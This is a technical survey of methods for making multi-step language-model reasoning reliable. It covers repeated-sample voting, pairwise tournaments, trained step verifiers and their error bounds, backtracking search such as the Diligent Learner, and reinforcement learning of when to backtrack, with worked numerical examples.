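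Some models' answers vary so little between runs that repeating a question gains almost nothing. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), models cast votes on behalf of individual people. Claude gave the same vote in all five runs for over 99 percent of the voters, and Llama did so for 84 to 90 percent. Using five runs instead of one did not measurably change the error for the worst-represented group.

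### Making the errors differ

For steps with unusually high error rates, Meyerson and colleagues propose rewording the prompt or otherwise adding noise to it, so that one odd phrasing doesn't skew every vote. They also suggest using a wider variety of agents. They didn't test either idea in the Hanoi run.

Rewording seems most promising when the error comes from how the problem is presented, such as when the model reads a list from the wrong end. It probably won't help if the model doesn't know how to do the step. *Model Capability Dominates* went further than rewording and gave each voter a different strategy for competition mathematics, such as starting from small cases or working backwards, but this didn't improve the vote.

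Whether mixing models improves a vote depends on whether they make different errors. Pushkin and Abbé found that o4-mini, GPT-5.2 and other models had trouble with largely different moves in Checkers Jumping, which suggests that a mixed vote could help there. On multiple-choice questions about Colombian law, models' errors overlapped much more. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent. Giving weak models the same vote as strong ones may explain part of the shortfall.

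A mix of models can also do better in a vote than its single-reply accuracy suggests. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) compares a mix of three small models with one of them, Phi-4-mini, at recognizing questions that mean the same thing. The mix was 0.05 percentage points less accurate with a single reply, but the researchers calculated that it would be 3.13 points more accurate with three votes and 4.56 with five. Selecting a model by its average step error and price, as Meyerson and colleagues did, can therefore lead to the wrong choice.

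Discarding suspect replies is wasteful if most of them are right. *Frustratingly Easy Majority Voting Using Length Conditioning* (2026) keeps long replies but gives them less weight, based on an estimate of how likely a reply of that length is to be correct. This would have saved little for MAKER, since long replies were rare and easy to replace with another sample. It could help more on hard mathematics problems, where a right answer may take a long argument.

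Pushkin and Abbé's own remedy, LEAD, uses later moves to settle disagreements about the current one. It first samples the next move several times and accepts it if all the samples agree. If they disagree, the model continues for eight moves from both the current position and the one before it. LEAD keeps only the continuations that match the moves already made, and counts their votes on the disputed move until one option leads by three. A wrong move can lead to a contradiction a few moves later, which gives the model a chance to correct it.

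With o4-mini, LEAD solved Checkers Jumping in 100 percent of runs at 143 moves, 56 percent at 168 and 76 percent at 195. Voting alone solved it in 76, 16 and 0 percent. But LEAD doesn't look ahead if the first replies are unanimous, so it can't catch a mistake that the model makes every time. If a wrong answer has a probability of 99 percent, 12 replies all agree on it 89 percent of the time.

### When the model also chooses the steps

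In the Hanoi run, people supplied the strategy and split the task into steps. Meyerson and colleagues also ran smaller trials on multiplication in which gpt-4.1-mini itself had to propose how to split the problem. One call splits it into two simpler problems and describes how to combine their answers. The system collects 2k − 1 such proposals, and other calls vote until one proposal has k votes. The system then splits each smaller problem the same way, down to a fixed depth, and uses further votes to choose the answers to the smallest problems and how to combine them.

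Accuracy rose with k, reaching 100 percent for products of two five-digit numbers and 95 percent for products of two six-digit numbers. Both were higher than the accuracy of a single call.

These votes replace the decomposition oracle in PAC-reasoning but lack its guarantee, since most of the voting calls may make the same mistake about how to split a problem. MAKER's formulas don't directly apply either, because the number of steps isn't known in advance and two good proposals may be worded differently. Meyerson and colleagues say that the framework would have to be extended to cover such cases, and they call the trials preliminary. Multiplication is also an easy test, since textbooks explain how to break it up.

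### Tournaments instead of vote counts

Voting can't select the right answer when a wrong one is more common, but a model may still recognize the right answer when it sees both. *Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes a knockout tournament. The model writes N candidate solutions, including their reasoning. The system pairs them at random, asks the model K times which solution in each pair is better, and sends the winners to the next round. The last solution left is the answer.

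For a given problem, let g be the probability that a candidate is right, and let c be the smallest probability that a single comparison picks the right solution over a wrong one. The theorem requires g to be above zero and c to be above one half. Then

P(final answer wrong) ≤ (1 − g)^N + ⌈log₂ N⌉ × exp(−2K(c − ½)²).

The first term is the chance that no candidate is correct. If at least one is, we follow a correct candidate through the tournament, and if it loses to another correct candidate, we follow that one instead. This path includes at most ⌈log₂ N⌉ matches. The second term bounds the chance that a wrong candidate wins any of them.

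Even one comparison per pair can be enough if there are many candidates. Let x be the share of right solutions in one round. A match produces a right winner if both solutions are right, which has probability x², or if exactly one is right and the comparison picks it, which has probability at least 2x(1 − x)c. In the earlier example, the right answer has probability 0.4. If the model picks a right solution over a wrong one 70 percent of the time, the share of right solutions rises from 40 percent to about 50 percent after one round, 60 after two and 90 after six. Six rounds start with 64 candidates and take 127 calls. MAKER's vote with k = 3 would be right only 23 percent of the time on this step, and a larger k would lower that probability.

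If the model picks the right solution over a wrong one only 30 percent of the time, the same tournament has a 4 percent chance of success. This could happen because whatever leads a model to write a wrong answer may also lead it to pick that answer. Chen and colleagues expect comparisons to help most when the model can compare two arguments side by side, as in engineering problems, and less when it lacks a fact.

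They also prove a bound for a league, in which the model compares each solution with several random others and the one with the highest average win rate is chosen. The bound holds even if the model consistently misjudges some pairs, as long as some correct solutions have a higher average win rate than every wrong one. But the bound is very loose. If the gap in win rates is 20 percentage points, guaranteeing 99 percent success on one problem requires about 2,900 candidates and over 8 million comparisons. Their league experiments used at most 16 candidates.

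On GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, the tournament raised the accuracy of a mix of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 from 45 percent with one candidate to 55 percent with 64. With eight candidates, which took about 40 calls, the tournament was already more accurate than a majority vote among 64. For Llama 3.1 alone, the tournament had no consistent advantage over voting.

Accuracy stayed far below 100 percent because many questions don't meet the theorem's conditions. On questions that seemed to meet them in an earlier trial, accuracy rose from 55 to 80 percent in new trials and then leveled off. The bound limits the probability of error on a single problem, where the randomness comes from the model's replies. Over a set of problems, it guarantees only that accuracy will eventually reach at least the share of problems that meet the conditions, and estimating that share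 requires problems with known answers.

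## Training a verifier and estimating its mistakes

Votes and tournaments fail when a model repeats a mistake and can't pick out the right answer when shown both. If the step also can't be checked exactly, another option is to train a verifier on examples of right and wrong reasoning. Some verifiers judge a whole solution at once. A process reward model judges each step, usually with a score between 0 and 1, and a cutoff determines whether the step is accepted or rejected. A general language model can also do this if prompted to criticize a solution step by step.

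Labels for whole solutions are easy to produce because a program can compare the final answer with a known one. But a right answer can follow from wrong reasoning. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) had experts check solutions that 12 open models wrote for mathematics problems. Among solutions with the right final answer, the share containing a wrong step was 3.5 percent for grade-school problems and 51.8 percent for Omni-MATH, the hardest of the four problem sets. A verifier that learns from final answers alone is therefore trained to accept a lot of faulty reasoning.

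Experts can label single steps, but this is slow and expensive. The Math-Shepherd system uses a cheaper method, in which a model finishes the solution many times from a given step and the system counts how often it reaches the right answer. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that this measures whether a step could lead to the right answer, not whether the step is correct. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports that a verifier trained on pseudo-labels, which a program infers without annotators, was very poor at finding the first wrong step. The best verifier in that comparison had additional large-scale training on step labels.

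### How many accepted steps are wrong

Suppose a solver gets 70 percent of steps right, and a verifier accepts 95 percent of right steps and 5 percent of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 proposed steps, 700 are right and the verifier accepts 665 of them. It also accepts 15 of the 300 wrong ones. So 15 of the 680 accepted steps, or 2.2 percent, are wrong.

In general, let p be the chance that a proposed step is right, a the chance that the verifier accepts a right step, and b its false acceptance rate, which is the chance that it accepts a wrong one. The share of accepted steps that are wrong is

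α = (1 − p)b / (pa + (1 − p)b).

This is the α in Liu and colleagues' retry bound. If the solver retries each step until the verifier accepts it, the probability that 50 accepted steps are all correct is (1 − 0.022)^50, or about 33 percent. Without the verifier, it would be about 1 in 56 million.

The same verifier leaves far more errors behind when the solver is weaker. The table keeps a at 95 percent.

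| Steps the solver gets right | Accepted steps wrong (b = 5%) | 50 steps all right (b = 5%) | Accepted steps wrong (b = 1%) | 50 steps all right (b = 1%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 0.05% | 97% | 0.01% | 99% |
| 90% | 0.6% | 75% | 0.1% | 94% |
| 70% | 2.2% | 33% | 0.4% | 80% |
| 50% | 5% | 8% | 1% | 59% |
| 30% | 11% | 0.3% | 2.4% | 30% |

False acceptances matter much more here than false rejections. In the 70 percent example, halving the false acceptance rate b to 2.5 percent cuts the share of wrong accepted steps from 2.2 to 1.1 percent. Removing every false rejection only cuts it to 2.1 percent, because a false rejection leads to another attempt without adding an error to the chain.

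The 33 percent figure depends on errors being independent and every step having the same rates. If the solver were instead right 95 percent of the time on half the steps and 45 percent on the other half, its average would still be 70 percent. But the chance that all 50 accepted steps are right would fall to 20 percent, because most accepted errors would come from the hard steps.

For a 90 percent chance of success over 50 steps at the original rates, b has to be about 0.47 percent. To show this with 99 percent confidence, a tester would need 983 independent wrong steps from the same solver, and the verifier would have to reject all of them.

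### Three kinds of guarantee for a learned verifier

Balcan and colleagues calculate how much training data a verifier needs for guarantees of different strengths. In the table, N is the number of candidate verifiers, and one of them must be perfect. The last column uses N = 1,000, ε = 5 percent, δ = 1 percent and η = 10 percent.

| Verifier | Training data | What it guarantees, with confidence 1 − δ | Enough examples | In numbers |
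| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple | Random solutions, each labelled with its first wrong step | It judges all but a share ε of similar solutions correctly | (ln N + ln(1/δ))/ε | 231 |
| Trustable | Random problems, each with all its correct solutions | On all but a share ε of problems, it accepts exactly the correct solutions | (ln N + ln(1/δ))/ε | 231 |
| Never accepts a faulty solution | Random problems, each with one random correct solution | On all but a share ε of problems, it accepts at least a share 1 − η of correct solutions | (N ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(ηε) | 139,551 |

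The first row is the familiar bound for a finite list. For an infinite list, the VC dimension measures size instead. It is the largest number of inputs that the verifiers on the list can label in every possible pattern of yes and no. The number of examples needed grows with the VC dimension times the logarithm of T, the maximum number of steps. The logarithm appears because a verifier's verdicts on m solutions depend on its answers to at most mT partial solutions.

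A trustable verifier needs no more training examples than a simple one because the learner can generate many negative examples from each problem. The learner arranges the problem's correct solutions as a tree and creates a negative example for every step that leaves the tree. One correct solution of 10 steps, with 1,000 possible steps at each point, gives 9,990 negative examples. Every faulty solution leaves the tree somewhere, so a verifier that accepts a faulty solution must also accept one of these negative examples. A verifier that classifies all of a problem's examples correctly is therefore right about every possible solution to it, and the usual bound limits how many other problems it can get wrong.

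This requires a finite set of possible steps and a complete list of correct solutions. That is realistic for a solver program that always follows the same rules, but much less so for ordinary language. A step of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10^94 possible forms, far too many to turn into negative examples. The verifier would also reject any valid argument missing from the list.

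The third kind of verifier can learn from one correct solution per problem. It keeps every candidate that accepts all the training solutions, and it accepts a new solution only if all the remaining candidates do. The perfect candidate always remains, so the verifier never accepts a faulty solution. At first it rejects many correct ones, but each training solution removes the candidates that would wrongly reject it. The remaining candidates could be any of the 2^N subsets of the original N, and the union bound has to cover them all, so the formula has N ln 2 where the others have ln N.

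Balcan and colleagues prove that some lists need a number of examples proportional to N. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of argument, exactly one kind is a fallacy, and each candidate rejects a different kind. After 250 correct examples, at least 750 kinds could still be the fallacy. To accept half of all correct arguments, the verifier has to accept about 250 of those kinds without evidence, so it accepts the fallacy with probability about one third. The same kind of lower bound applies to a learner that has to choose a single candidate from the list, even if its verifier doesn't have to accept anything.

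The learner needs fewer examples when the list of candidates has a helpful structure. Suppose each candidate allows a different subset of n axioms, which makes 2^n candidates. The learner can allow exactly the axioms it has seen in correct solutions, and it then needs a number of examples proportional to n instead of 2^n. The same approach works for any list that is intersection-closed, meaning that for any two candidates, the list also contains one that accepts exactly what both accept.

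If no candidate is perfect, the number of examples needed to come within ε of the best one grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, for both simple and trustable verifiers. With the values in the table, it rises from 231 to 9,765. The proof that the third kind of verifier never accepts a faulty solution also no longer holds, because it requires that a perfect candidate always remain in the group.

### Why accuracy on typical solutions is not enough

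Suppose a solver writes 50 different wrong solutions to a problem it can't solve. A verifier with a false acceptance rate of 5 percent will accept at least one of them 92 percent of the time, if its verdicts are independent. The guarantee for a simple verifier allows this, but on most problems a trustable verifier would reject all 50.

Requiring no false acceptances can be very demanding, as the example with 1,000 kinds of argument shows. In *Verify to Amplify*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) allow the verifier to make a few. Their verifier learns while in use. Solutions arrive in any order, possibly in response to earlier verdicts, and after each verdict an expert reveals the first wrong step. With a list of 1,000 candidate verifiers that includes a perfect one, their formula limits the total number of mistakes as follows.

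| False acceptances allowed | Most mistakes of both kinds |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 999 |
| 1 | 44 |
| 2 | 18 |
| 3 | 12 |
| 8 | 9 |

In the example with 1,000 kinds of argument, a verifier that must never accept a fallacy has to reject each kind until the expert approves it, so it can make 999 false rejections. If it is allowed one false acceptance, it can accept everything until the expert corrects it. That correction identifies the fallacy, so the verifier makes only one mistake in total.

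Such a verifier can also make a weak solver useful. A solver that gets each next step right 10 percent of the time completes a 10-step solution once in 10 billion attempts. If a verifier checks repeated attempts at each step, the system can solve most problems where the solver has at least a 10 percent chance of getting every step right. The verifier's false acceptances determine how often the system returns a wrong solution, and its false rejections determine how often the system gives up.

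The training data has to come from the solver working with the verifier while the verifier is learning. Balcan and colleagues prove that, for some lists of verifiers, training only on records of the solver working with an expert can raise the false acceptance rate by a factor proportional to the VC dimension. This happens because a false rejection by the learned verifier can send the solver down a path that the records hardly cover. If each training problem comes with a small, complete set of correct solutions, the expert can be a program that uses them to answer the verifier's questions.

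### Learning to write the chain instead

In *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025) study how a model learns to write a chain rather than judge one. They assume that one unknown rule produces every token of the chain, as a language model applies the same weights at each step. The learner has to find a rule, from a known class, that gives the right final token after T steps.

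If the class has N rules, 2(ln N + ln(1/δ))/ε examples are enough for chains of any length, because running a rule for longer doesn't add rules to the class. Errors build up over many steps, but the union bound applies directly to whole chains, and a rule that goes wrong at any step of a training chain fails that example.

For an infinite class, the number of examples needed depends on whether the learner sees the intermediate steps. It grows with the VC dimension times log T if the learner sees the full chains, but can grow with the VC dimension times T if it sees only the questions and final answers. Joshi and colleagues prove that this faster growth is unavoidable for some classes. For chains of 1,000 steps, the learner could then need hundreds of times more examples if the steps are hidden.

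Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser (2026), in *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging*, remove even the log T factor by training several generators on random resamples of the same chains and having them vote on each token. For chains of 1,000 tokens and δ = 1 percent, this takes 18 generators. A single generator that fits all the training chains can need the extra factor of log T because it has to be right at every step by itself. With voting, the chain can still be correct when different generators are wrong at different steps.

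Like the guarantee for a simple verifier, these guarantees are averages over questions from a fixed distribution. They also assume that the training chains come from a single rule in the class. Learning to write solutions and learning to verify them are equivalent when each problem has one correct solution and there are few possible next steps. A program can then write the solution by trying each possible next step until a trustable verifier accepts one. In other cases, writing can be much harder than verifying. Balcan and colleagues give the example of a logic puzzle with exactly one solution. A program can check a proposed solution quickly but, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, can't always find the correct one quickly.

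### VeriBound and the size of PAC-Bayes bounds

The bounds so far depend on the number of candidates or their VC dimension, and both can be enormous for a neural network. PAC-Bayes bounds instead measure how much a model learned from the data. Before seeing the data, the learner chooses a prior, which is a probability distribution over possible verifiers. Training produces a second distribution, the posterior. With m independent labelled examples, the average error of verifiers drawn from the posterior is at most

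training error + √((KL + ln(2√m/δ)) / (2m)),

with probability at least 1 − δ. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior. If the prior treats N candidates equally and the posterior picks one, KL is ln N, the same quantity as in the bound for a finite list.

With 40,000 labelled steps and δ = 1 percent, the bound is 3.7 percentage points above the training error when the KL is 100, 11 points above when it is 1,000, and 35 points above when it is 10,000. At a KL of 100,000, the bound exceeds 100 percent and so gives no information.

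Rahman and Alsharari (2026), in *VeriBound*, apply this inequality to process reward models trained on formally labelled steps. They build on FOVER, which labels steps using the logical constraint solver Z3 and the proof checker Isabelle. FOVER's verifiers also got better at judging ordinary mathematics and other reasoning that these tools can't check, and VeriBound is meant to explain why.

To cover such new tasks, the bound adds the share of wrong labels and the total variation distance D between the distributions of training and test steps. More data doesn't reduce either term. D is the largest difference between the probabilities of the same set of steps under the two distributions. If the notation alone nearly always reveals whether a step comes from a formal proof or a school mathematics problem, D is close to 1. The bound is then close to or above 100 percent, so it doesn't explain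 the transfer between these tasks.

The reported values look much better, but they are inconsistent with the theorem and with one another. The theorem adds D to the bound in full, yet in one table D rises from 5 to 30 percent while the bound rises by only 8.4 percentage points. Another table lists a bound of 15.2 percent on the verifier's error, while the paper's main results imply a measured error of 21.4 percent. The tables don't report the KL values.

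Even a valid bound of 15.2 percent would be too weak for long chains. If a solver gets 70 percent of steps right and all of the verifier's errors are false acceptances, up to 17.8 percent of accepted steps would be wrong. At that rate, a chain of 10 accepted steps would be right only 14 percent of the time.

Rahman and Alsharari also give a formula for best-of-K selection, in which a solver writes K solutions and the verifier picks the one with the best score. The formula in their introduction differs from the one in their theorem. Their definition picks the solution with the highest total score, although a high score means a step is probably wrong.

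The theorem's version is false even with that definition corrected. Suppose solutions have 10 steps, and half of them contain one wrong step that makes the answer wrong. A verifier that gives every step the same passing score misjudges 5 percent of steps. For K = 5, the formula says the chance of a wrong final answer is at most 7.2 percent. But every solution gets the same score from this verifier, so the choice among them is random and the final answer is wrong half the time.

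The formula for accepted errors gives a safer estimate if the system returns the first solution that the verifier accepts. The formula correctly gives 50 percent here when p is the share of right solutions and a and b are measured on whole solutions. Picking the highest-scoring solution is harder to analyze because the result depends on how the verifier ranks solutions as well as which ones it accepts.

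### How well verifiers find the first wrong step

ProcessBench contains 3,400 solutions, and a verifier has to identify the first wrong step in each or report that there is none. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the verifier's accuracy on solutions with errors and on those without, so a verifier that accepts everything scores zero. At least three experts had to agree on each label. Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30 percent of the solutions, mostly because the experts couldn't agree, so the test leaves out many of the cases that are hardest to judge.

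Pandit and colleagues built a harder test from 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for 80 recent competition problems. Experts labelled all 1,860 steps, 780 of them as wrong. Claude Sonnet 4 got over half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were correct at every step.

On this test, the process reward model Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 37.3 for finding the first error, compared with 78.3 on ProcessBench. Weaker verifiers accepted nearly every step. Llama 3.3 70B had an average accuracy of 49.4 percent over faulty and flawless solutions, but an F1 of only 2.5. These figures imply that it correctly accepted about 98 percent of the flawless solutions and found the first error in about 1 percent of the faulty ones.

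GPT-5 did best, with an average accuracy of 70.6 percent at finding the first error and 86.5 percent at judging single steps. The same calculation puts its accuracy at 94 percent on one kind of step, right or wrong, and 79 percent on the other, but can't determine which is which. If it catches 94 percent of wrong steps, about 5 percent of the steps it accepts on this test are wrong, compared with about 14 percent if it catches 79 percent. Benchmarks should therefore report accuracy on right and wrong steps separately, because the same F1 score can correspond to very different risks that an accepted step is wrong.

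GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and newer models are probably better. *Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to locate errors in other models' reasoning. A second OpenAI model reviewed 48 of these locations and confirmed an estimated 90 percent. Because the sample is so small, this figure is uncertain by roughly 10 points either way, and the two models may make the same mistakes. The review covered only errors that Astra had flagged, so it doesn't measure how many Astra missed.

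Verifiers for AI agents have a similar problem. On *AgentProcessBench* (2026), which tests how well models judge the steps of tool-using agents, the best model labelled 81.6 percent of steps correctly but found the first error only 65.8 percent of the time. One early mistake can cause many later ones, which may be easier to see, and a verifier that flags only a later step has accepted the original error. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found that leading models also make the opposite mistake and flag too many steps when they judge agents, which would make a system retry work that was already right.

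None of these tests is large enough to certify a verifier for long chains. If the steps were independent, a verifier that caught all 780 wrong steps in Hard2Verify would have a false acceptance rate below 0.59 percent with 99 percent confidence. That bound is still above the 0.47 percent needed in the 50-step example. The steps aren't independent, because they come from only 200 solutions and the experts also marked a step as wrong if it relied on an earlier mistake.

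## Searching for a correct chain of steps

The error rate among accepted chains is separate from the amount of computation needed to find a chain to accept. A perfect check of the final answer ensures that no wrong chain is accepted, but the search for one that passes can still be hopelessly slow.

Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and the model gets each step right half the time. If the system can check only complete solutions, it needs an average of 2^20 attempts (about a million), which is about 21 million steps. If it can check each step perfectly as soon as the model writes it, it needs an average of two tries per step, which is 40 steps in total.

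Splitting the work without checking the parts saves much less. In *Compositional Hardness of Code in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Rothberg and colleagues (2024) studied programs whose parts can be tested only after they are combined. If the model writes two parts in separate contexts and gets each right one time in ten, both are right one time in 100. On their assumptions, the odds are worse in a single context because the text about one part adds noise when the model writes the other. They estimate that this noise lowers the probability of a correct token by a factor of about e^0.2 when the model is moderately unsure. Over 50 such tokens, that would multiply the number of attempts needed by about 22,000. They tested Llama 3 and Mistral models, so the effect may be much smaller in current models.

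If each part has its own test, the same two parts take about 20 attempts instead of 100. Without these tests, a system could still write ten versions of each part and try all 100 combinations, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of parts.

Checking steps helps only if the system rejects the steps that fail. *LogicTrack* (2026), which checks reasoning with formal logic solvers, allows two attempts at a step and then continues with the better-scoring one, even if both failed. If each attempt independently had a 50 percent chance of failing, a quarter of steps would fail twice and still be kept, and 99.7 percent of 20-step chains would contain at least one such step. The search always finishes, but the retry bound of Liu and colleagues no longer applies.

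### Valid steps that lead nowhere

A step can be valid and still be useless. *From Reasoning to Super-Intelligence* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2025) gives the example of proving that no positive integers a, b and c without common factors satisfy a² + b² = 6c². One approach compares the remainders of the two sides after division by some number. Dividing by 2 shows that a and b are both odd, which doesn't lead to a contradiction. Dividing by 3 does, because the right side is a multiple of 3 and squares leave a remainder of 0 or 1, so a and b must both be multiples of 3. Then 6c² is a multiple of 9, so c is also a multiple of 3, and the three numbers have a common factor.

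A partial chain counts as correct here only if some continuation turns it into a complete solution within a length limit. A validator can check a finished solution, but telling whether a partial chain is correct may require following it further.

Their Diligent Learner is a language model trained to search under these conditions. At each point, it can write another step, declare the solution finished, or backtrack, which means returning to an earlier step on the current path. This is a depth-first search, since the model follows one path until it finishes or backtracks. After backtracking, it sees only the path from the problem to the step it returned to. This keeps failed attempts out of its context, but the model may repeat them.

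The method assumes that from nearly every correct partial chain, the model's next step keeps the chain correct with probability at least γ. It also assumes that from nearly every failed path, the model returns to the last point where the chain was still correct.

The second assumption keeps the search short. Suppose every step has two plausible options and the first step was wrong. A search that always returns to the previous step may go through 2^19, or 524,288, continuations before it reconsiders the first step. The depth-first version of Tree of Thoughts, an earlier search method, backtracks this way, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove that it can take exponential time.

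### The bound on backtracking

Let T be the length limit, counting the problem itself as the first entry, and let q be a small probability. The system allows B attempts at each step, where

B = ln(T/q) / γ, rounded up.

If exceptions to each assumption have probability at most γq/(2T), the search finds a correct solution with probability at least 1 − 4q. It backtracks at most (B − 1)(T − 1) times.

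The proof bounds the probability that the search fails in going from one correct step to the next. All B attempts at a step fail with probability at most (1 − γ)^B, which is no more than q/T. Finding a correct step takes at most 1/γ attempts on average, so exceptions to the assumptions add at most q/(2T) to the probability of failure. Over fewer than T steps, the total is at most 1.5q, which is tighter than the paper's bound of 4q.

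For a 20-step solution with γ = 50 percent and q = 1 percent, T must be at least 22. The system then needs up to 16 attempts per step and backtracks at most 315 times, typically about 20. The table shows the average number of steps written when γ is 50 percent and backtracking is perfect. In the third column, the model detects a dead end only when the path is one step longer than the solution.

| Steps in the solution | Complete attempts only | Backtracking from late dead ends | Every step checked at once |
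| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 10,240 | 75 | 20 |
| 20 | 21 million | 250 | 40 |
| 50 | 6 × 10^16 | 1,375 | 100 |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10^32 | 5,250 | 200 |

When errors are detected late, the amount of computation grows with the square of the chain's length, which is still far slower than exponential growth. Unlike voting, the search can succeed even if the correct step isn't the most common one. A γ of 10 percent is enough if the other conditions hold.

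Those conditions are strict, however. In the 20-step example, the model may backtrack to the wrong place only about once in 8,800 failures. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua remark that the search can tolerate a fixed probability of not going back far enough, because it then fails again and can backtrack again. Going back too far discards correct steps, so it has to stay rare.

The validator may also make mistakes. If it independently accepts each dead end as a finished solution with 1 percent probability, the 20-step search returns a wrong solution 18 percent of the time. With γ at 10 percent, the search reaches about 180 dead ends on average and returns a wrong solution 82 percent of the time. A search that generates complete attempts would almost always return a wrong solution, so searching step by step makes accepted chains more reliable and needs less computation.

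### Learning when to go back

Textbooks contain finished solutions but few false starts, so the Diligent Learner has to generate false starts of its own. Training first gives the model each worked solution without the last step. The model tries several times to supply that step, and its failures become examples of when to backtrack. Training then removes one more step. To check whether a newly written step can lead to a solution, the system runs the search it has already learned for the remaining steps. It stops after trying a number of paths proportional to the number of steps left, so it doesn't spend an exponential amount of computation on a step that can't lead to a solution.

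The paper's main theorem is that this training works if writing a useful next step and backtracking to the right place are both efficiently learnable from examples.

To show why the second ability matters, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua construct a network with two parallel lanes, only one of which leads to the exit. The right starting lane depends on whether an even or odd number of switches in a large set are on, a pattern that gradient-based training would take exponentially long to learn. Every later move follows a simple rule. A model trained only on correct routes picks the wrong lane half the time and then reaches a dead end, which its training data never included. It gets through a series of 20 such networks about once in a million runs. A model that goes back to the start of the current network after a dead end needs about 40 lane choices to get through all 20.

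In this puzzle, a dead end is obvious once the model reaches it, but it may not be obvious that a proof strategy is failing. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua acknowledge that they have not yet validated their assumptions on real reasoning data. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) turns the method into a training framework with a checker for each task, and measures whether models backtrack to points from which a solution is still possible.

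Models can also learn to backtrack through reinforcement learning, which rewards them for the outcome of their own attempts. *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (Wei and Kim, 2026) proves this for a network of roads with W branches, one of which ends at the target. Each branch has K pairs of junctions, and L parallel roads join the two junctions in each pair. A model trained only on shortest routes learns to go forward. When it has to come back from a dead end, each time it crosses a pair it chooses at random between one road leading further back and L roads leading forward again. If it takes a forward road, it heads for the dead end again. It needs to choose the road back about K times in a row, so its search time grows in proportion to W × L^K.

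Rewarding the model for reaching the target and penalizing long routes teaches it to retreat all the way, and the time then grows only with W × K. If L is 5 and K is 10, L^K is about 10 million. Training another model on routes from the first one gives the same improvement.

Wei and Kim let every attempt continue until it reaches the target and earns the reward, so their result doesn't contradict Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, who argue that reinforcement learning gets no signal when nearly every attempt fails. Real training, however, has to cut attempts off. Wei and Kim's model is also just a table of probabilities for the next road, and it doesn't use the target's name to choose a branch.

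Backtracking may be a waste of effort on short problems. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) compares models trained on records of depth-first search with models that write solutions directly and get several tries. Backtracking did better on Sudoku, where a search can go deep, but worse on CountDown, an arithmetic game with a search only three levels deep. At γ = 50 percent, a three-step solution takes eight complete attempts on average, so backtracking can save little.

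### Measuring γ

The compute needed for the search stays low only if γ doesn't shrink towards zero as the chain gets longer. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) measured γ on a puzzle with exactly one right next step.

The puzzle has a long hidden list of terms, each depending on three bits out of 12. In any example, some terms are switched on, and a switched-on term counts if its three bits are all 1. The example's label shows only whether the number of terms that count is odd or even. The model receives the first g terms and 32 labelled examples, and it must identify the next term. It can work out how the known terms affect each label, remove that effect, and look for the three bits that explain what remains. There are 220 possible answers, so a random guess is right 0.45 percent of the time.

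Two large models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, gave these numbers of correct answers.

| Known terms (g) | Sol, no tools | Opus, no tools | Sol, running code | Opus, running code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 44 of 50 | 49 of 50 |

Four of Sol's six failures with code at 255 terms were server errors.

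Without tools, the accuracy of smaller Qwen3 models, with 4 and 30 billion parameters, fell to about chance by 31 known terms. When they could write and run code, the versions trained to reason at length stayed accurate at that depth. Code also improved the accuracy of the versions that answer more directly, but it still fell as g increased.

A further test suggests that the models' success depends on running the code. After the two Qwen3 reasoning models had solved a step with code, Koplow and colleagues disabled code execution and asked for the next step, leaving the earlier program and its output in the context. The models got at most 0.4 percent of these next steps right, and three chances to revise didn't help.

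These results probably reflect the difficulty of long calculations more than the difficulty of search. On average, half the known terms are switched on in each example, so with 127 known terms the model has to evaluate about 2,000 terms correctly within one "step". If each evaluation has a 0.1 percent chance of error and any error spoils the answer, the model would succeed about 13 percent of the time with 127 known terms and about 2 percent of the time with 255. Code avoids this build-up of errors, and splitting the calculation into smaller steps might also help.

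A search can still succeed when γ is low. If γ is 3 percent, a search with a perfect validator needs about 33 tries per step, and even pure guessing needs only 220 on this puzzle. But when the next step is a free-form idea in a proof, the chance of guessing it is practically zero, so the search would fail if γ fell to chance. Koplow and colleagues also supplied the correct earlier terms each time, so they measured single steps rather than complete searches.

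### Keeping several partial solutions

Often a system cannot reliably recognize a dead end and has only a process reward model, which scores partial solutions. *Reject, Resample, Repeat* (Golowich, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyzes how well a search can do when these scores are imperfect. It treats each score as an estimate of how likely the language model is to reach a correct answer if it continues from that point, and assumes that scores for complete answers are exact.

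Sequential Monte Carlo, a version of particle filtering, keeps N partial solutions, called particles, and the model adds a step to each. The system then weights each particle by its new score divided by its old one, and draws N particles at random in proportion to the weights. Particles with high weights tend to be copied and those with low weights dropped. Suppose four particles each had a score of 0.5 and now score 0.8, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1. On average, the next round has 2 copies of the first, 1.5 of the second and a quarter of each of the others.

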